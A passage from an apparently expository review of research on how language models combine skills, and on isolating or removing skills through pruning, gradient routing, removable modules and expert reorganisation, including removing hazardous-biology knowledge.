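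They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on pairs of functions, with one applied to the output of the other, and tested it on functions left out of this stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. When reinforcement learning used only single functions, accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. With supervised training on correct solutions to the same pairs, accuracy on combinations of three never exceeded 2.6%.

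The model's mistakes also changed. Before this training, it ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its wrong answers on three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of its mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

Yuan and colleagues next tested whether the ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, you can write 3 × 5 + 7. They taught a model the basic skills of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning only on the string task. Training on combined string functions raised the model's accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, while training on single functions raised it to only about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely at Countdown.

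This is the strongest evidence here that a model can learn a new ability that different tasks share. Better formatting can't explain most of the gain, because practice on single functions should have improved formatting too. On problems with five string functions, the trained model's lead also grew with more attempts, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. But the first stage taught the functions only one at a time, so it may have weakened a general ability to follow nested instructions, and reinforcement learning may have only restored it.

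Yuan and colleagues' result fits the Skill-Mix evidence for a general skill of combining skills, which Arora and Goyal's theory leaves out.

Other experiments had mixed results:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills usually could not solve problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in the training.
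- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if earlier supervised training had included two-part problems. Without them, the model may have failed every attempt and so had nothing to learn from.
- Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, trained a network from scratch on chains of symbol replacements. Reinforcement learning then solved problems that the original network rarely solved even with many more attempts.
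- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models could combine programming skills they had learned through reinforcement learning, but still scored near zero on problems that needed a completely different kind of solution.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has if it already sometimes succeeds at combining them. They give little reason to expect reinforcement learning to supply skills the model lacks. In the Countdown experiment, a shared ability raised scores only where the model also had the skills specific to the task, much as process overlap theory predicts for general and specific processes.

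### Adding a skill without changing the model

The training described so far changed the network's parameters, so it could also have changed unrelated abilities. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) avoided this in *Skill Neologisms* by adding new tokens for a skill to a model's vocabulary. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only the numbers for the new tokens. If a prompt doesn't contain the new tokens, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

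They taught a small Qwen model seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, and how to combine these operations. They then froze the model and trained 20 tokens for each of two new operations. One moved the digits to the right, and the other replaced odd digits with 0 and even ones with 1.

The training examples combined each new operation with all but one of the familiar ones. When the researchers later paired the new operations with the one they had held out, average accuracy was 72% for moving digits and 85% for replacing them. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, did well on the combinations used in training but worst on the held-out ones.

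Practice at combining skills mattered here too. When the training examples used each new operation only on its own, accuracy on the held-out pairs was just 46% and 36%. Using many more than 20 tokens also made the skills harder to combine, probably because the larger set could fit the training examples too closely.

The two new operations could also work together, although Berthon and colleagues had trained their tokens separately. *When Skills Fail to Compose* found that separately trained skills almost never combined, but it placed the learned vectors before the whole input. Berthon and colleagues put theirs where the name of the operation would normally go, and had first trained the model extensively on combining such operations. Either difference could explain the better result.

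They also tried the method on ordinary language, training separate tokens for two kinds of argument that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model handled badly, with 300 examples for each. With both sets of tokens in the prompt, the model could usually write a text containing both kinds of argument. The test covered only one pair of skills and 50 requests, and most real skills are harder to define precisely enough to build training examples.

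With this method, a developer can add a skill without changing anything else in the model, but the new skill still depends on the rest of the model because the tokens can only steer computations that the frozen network already performs. Berthon and colleagues note that earlier work suggests such tokens can't teach a task too different from what the model learned in pretraining. The method therefore takes few resources to add a narrow skill, but only to a model already trained to have the broader abilities that skill depends on.

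## Can one skill be trained alone or cut out of a network?

A developer who wants a network with one skill and little else could train it on that skill alone, or start with a general network and remove its other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried both approaches in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

### A skill that networks fail to learn alone

Their first experiment extends the parity problem used to test the quantization model. In the original, one control bit was on at a time and selected one subtask. In the new version, several can be on at once, and the network must compute whether the bits of all the selected subtasks together contain an odd or even number of ones.

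Suppose subtask A uses three bits, 1, 0 and 0, and subtask B uses three others, 1, 1 and 0. The answer is odd with only A's control bit on and even with only B's on. With both on, there are three ones, so the answer is odd. A network that already has the answers to A and B can work out the combined answer without the six bits, because an odd number plus an even number is always odd.

The main experiment used 64 ordinary bits and four simple tasks of four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on the four simple tasks and the composite task, with equal numbers of examples of each, and 27 of them learned the composite task. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. The successful networks typically needed at most 200 million examples, only a fifth of them composite, so the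 networks that failed saw about 50 times as many composite examples.

Parity is hard to learn directly because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 bits still predicts no better than chance, so training gets almost no signal until the network uses all 16. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. These counts roughly indicate the difference in difficulty, although networks don't try the sets one by one. Once a network can do the four simple tasks, the composite task becomes a parity problem with four inputs.

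If this explanation is right, a second hidden layer should help, because it can combine the answers from the first. Networks with only one hidden layer did learn the composite task more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to give them as many parameters as the larger networks didn't help (16 of 40). But even these networks did better than the ones trained on the composite task alone, although they had no later layer to combine the simple answers, so combining answers across layers can't be the whole explanation.

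Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is fairly contrived, and that developers can train good specialised models in many areas. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need training on a broad collection of text. Partial progress also earns some credit on most real tasks. A model that only half understands a program can still predict many of its tokens.

The networks also needed only the skills that make up the composite task. A developer who knew every skill that programming depends on could in principle train a model on only those. Nobody has a complete list of these skills, and training on a broad collection of text is an easy way to cover most of them.

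### Cutting down a trained network

The other route is pruning, or deleting parts of a trained network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks that used different bits, each with three simple tasks and their composite. They wanted to keep one composite task and lose the other, so they measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first.

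Some neurons mattered for both families. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could while keeping the wanted task, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. The result depended heavily on the network's random starting values, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted task permanently.

They then trained the networks further on the wanted task, adding a penalty to the loss:

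λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²).

Here g runs over the neurons, the θ_i are the parameters attached to neuron g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two neurons whose square roots are each 1 contribute 2 in total, while a single neuron with the same sum of squares contributes √2, or 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones, and it shrinks any neuron that the wanted task doesn't use. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons, and the unwanted task did not come back at any level of pruning.

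They tried to strip a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, of everything except the ability to predict Python code. Deleting neurons one at a time to measure their effects would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They deleted the feed-forward neurons with the smallest estimated effects, along with some of the channels that carry information between layers, and then retrained the model on Python. This took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or training one to imitate a larger Llama model.

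But deleting parts at random worked about as well. Pruning by rating gave a lower loss at first, but the difference nearly disappeared with retraining. In one comparison, the model pruned by rating returned to the original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps, and by then the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. The model doesn't seem to have a separate set of Python neurons, or at least not one that this method can find. The ratings were poor for channels, where the estimated effects correlated with the measured ones at only 0.05, compared with 0.80 for neurons.

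The study tested the pruned models only on Python, so although they were smaller, they may have kept most of their other abilities.

### Spread out or shared

Two skills can depend on the same neurons without having any computation in common. Suppose skill A uses a signal a, skill B uses a signal b, and two neurons carry a + b and a − b. Later parts of the network can recover a by averaging the two neurons, and b by taking half their difference. Deleting either neuron damages both skills. But subtracting a from both neurons leaves b and −b, which removes skill A's signal without affecting skill B.

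*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to look for such separations. The method splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters. It trains these components so that researchers can switch off the ones an input doesn't use without changing the output. A component doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron.

If both skills instead use one multiplication procedure, as in the compression example, you can't delete that procedure for skill A and keep it for skill B, however you divide up the parameters. Only this kind of sharing limits isolation in principle. Spreading also makes isolation harder, especially in a crowded network where the signals can't all be at right angles, but a larger network or different training can reduce the problem.

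Researchers can find out which kind of overlap a network has by reorganising it and checking whether removing one skill still damages the other. In the parity networks, the penalty separated the two families, so most of their overlap must have come from spreading.

A similar comparison exists for mixture-of-experts language models, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward blocks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. In ordinary models of this kind, experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than in subjects like law or algebra. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and restricted all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Documents on similar subjects then came to use similar experts.

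When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point. In an ordinary model with the same design and training text, it fell by about 10 points. With all their experts, the two models performed similarly on MMLU (42.8% and 42.4%), though the reorganised one was slightly worse at school arithmetic (12.0% against 13.9%). The ordinary model therefore depended on so many experts mostly because of how it was trained, not because the subjects required it.

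When a skill is spread across a network, removing one part may also fail to show what that part does. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports that removing a single expert the router had chosen for a concept, such as religion, did not reliably harm the model's handling of that concept more than removing a comparable expert. The rest of the model may have compensated.

### Choosing where a network stores a skill

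Developers can also decide before training where in the network a skill should go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parts of the network each text can change. In ordinary training, every text can adjust every parameter. The researchers instead add some new neurons, let text that teaches the skill adjust mainly those, and delete them at the end. A little training on other text then repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

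In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they first tried to remove the ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When they had labelled every such story, leaving those stories out of training gave the most lasting removal. When some had no label, gradient routing removed more of the ability than leaving out the labelled stories did.

They call the likely reason absorption. Once the new neurons help predict labelled stories about trees, they also help with unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. However, the model got worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

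The side effects were larger in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and then on two biology texts, the increases were only 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on web text. The neurons had clearly helped predict ordinary text too, but the rest of the network could take over most of that function.

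Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce this damage. They reserved one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer for the target subject, and trained the model as follows:

1. On text about the target subject, the network uses all its parts, but only the reserved ones change.
2. On text known to be about something else, the reserved parts are off, so the others learn to manage without them.
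3. On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual.
4. At the end, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero.

One of their models, with 64 million parameters, learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Larger models had less leakage.

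The researchers also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given loss on general subjects, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text, but it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general loss. It took 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed. A model that had biology removed by a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

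In the Wikipedia experiment, leaving out only the biology articles made a model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, but better at predicting those on culture, geography and history, because it trained on more of those articles. Biology therefore seems to overlap with closely related subjects but very little with history. The experiment used small models and measured only loss, so the effect on exam scores could be different.

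### Larger models and finished models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) applied this approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) to a main network that was always active. Switching off a module left the model about as weak in that subject as if it had never trained on the subject's text, and hardly affected its performance on general text. The modules can be switched on in any combination, so one training run can replace many runs that each filter out different subjects.

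Their measurements also give a rough idea of how much a model learns about one subject from training on others. In a test on children's stories, a small model trained without stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through its training. With a removable module instead of filtering, the figure was 61%. A model can therefore learn most of what it needs for these stories from other stories.

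For the four specialist subjects, the equivalent figure fell as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which carries over to every subject, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject. This would also explain why the gap in medicine widened with model size in Rathi and Radford's filtering study. If the trend continues, specialist knowledge should become easier to separate in larger models. But Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when the abilities a developer wants to keep overlap heavily with those the developer wants to remove.

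All these methods require control over pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead moved knowledge between experts in mixture-of-experts models that were already pretrained. They added eight experts to every layer, copied from those used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakened the originals. They then trained the models further, updating only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text. Finally, they deleted the new experts and applied a standard unlearning method to the hazardous knowledge that remained.

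On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 83.2% in the original model to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts before the cleanup lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random old experts left it at 78.9%. The choice of experts mattered a great deal in Intern-S2, unlike the choice of parts in the Llama experiment, because the researchers had first put the knowledge in the new experts.

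The damage to Qwen3.5 was uneven. Accuracy on ten ordinary biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy on all other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%.

That looks like sharing between neighbouring subjects, and a comparison on Intern-S2 partly supports this. When Jin and colleagues used only the cleanup, the hazardous score fell to 33.3%, while the neighbouring subjects stayed at 85.8%, close to the original 88.7%. But ordinary further training on data without life sciences brought the hazardous score back to 81.0%, so the cleanup had not really removed the knowledge. With the full method, the neighbouring subjects fell to 68.2%, and the hazardous score recovered only to 55.0%.

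Thorough removal of hazardous biology may therefore require removing some ordinary biology too. The text used to define hazardous biology may also have contained a lot of ordinary biology, in which case the researchers removed ordinary biology because they had routed it along with the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford's results make this second explanation more likely, since filtering medical tokens out of pretraining lowered biology scores only slightly.

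Researchers have also extended the approach beyond subjects. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) confines memorised passages to chosen neurons, though this works less well when the labels that identify repeated passages are very inconsistent. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning, adding one removable set of parameters for unwanted behaviour and another for everything else.

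### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end with two possible explanations of why today's models are so general. A model may have learned a large and varied collection of circuits, each for its own task, in which case a developer should be able to build a strong specialist by moving the relevant circuits into a smaller network. Or the model's intelligence may come from a single algorithm. A specialist would then need the whole algorithm, and a narrow model as strong as a general one could be hard to build.

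Their own experiments don't show which explanation is right. The parity result fits a collection of circuits in which some depend on others, so that a specialist needs every circuit its own circuit depends on. The Llama result fits either explanation, because no neuron would be specific to Python whether one algorithm handled everything or separate circuits were spread over the same neurons.

The quarter-sized models that Wang and colleagues extracted are better evidence for separate circuits. They did at least as well as models of the same size trained from scratch, which is roughly what a developer would hope to get by moving circuits. But they all kept the attention heads and an expert that is active for all tokens, and those parts could still have been running a common algorithm.

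Results from an earlier design, DEMix, suggest that a network needs some shared part. DEMix gives each subject its own feed-forward block, with no shared block. Roland and colleagues report that it performed badly when some subjects had much less text than others, because each block had to learn the basic structure of language separately. The successful methods all keep a large general network and remove something small from it. This fits a general core with many separable specialities better than it fits entirely shared or entirely separate skills.

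It is still unclear what the core contains, because the skills these studies removed from language models were mostly languages, subjects or kinds of story. None tried to move multi-step reasoning into a removable part. Absorption might make this more practical than filtering reasoning out of the training text, because researchers would have to label only some of the reasoning. If deleting the removable part also lowered scores in subjects where they had labelled no reasoning, the subjects would share more than language.
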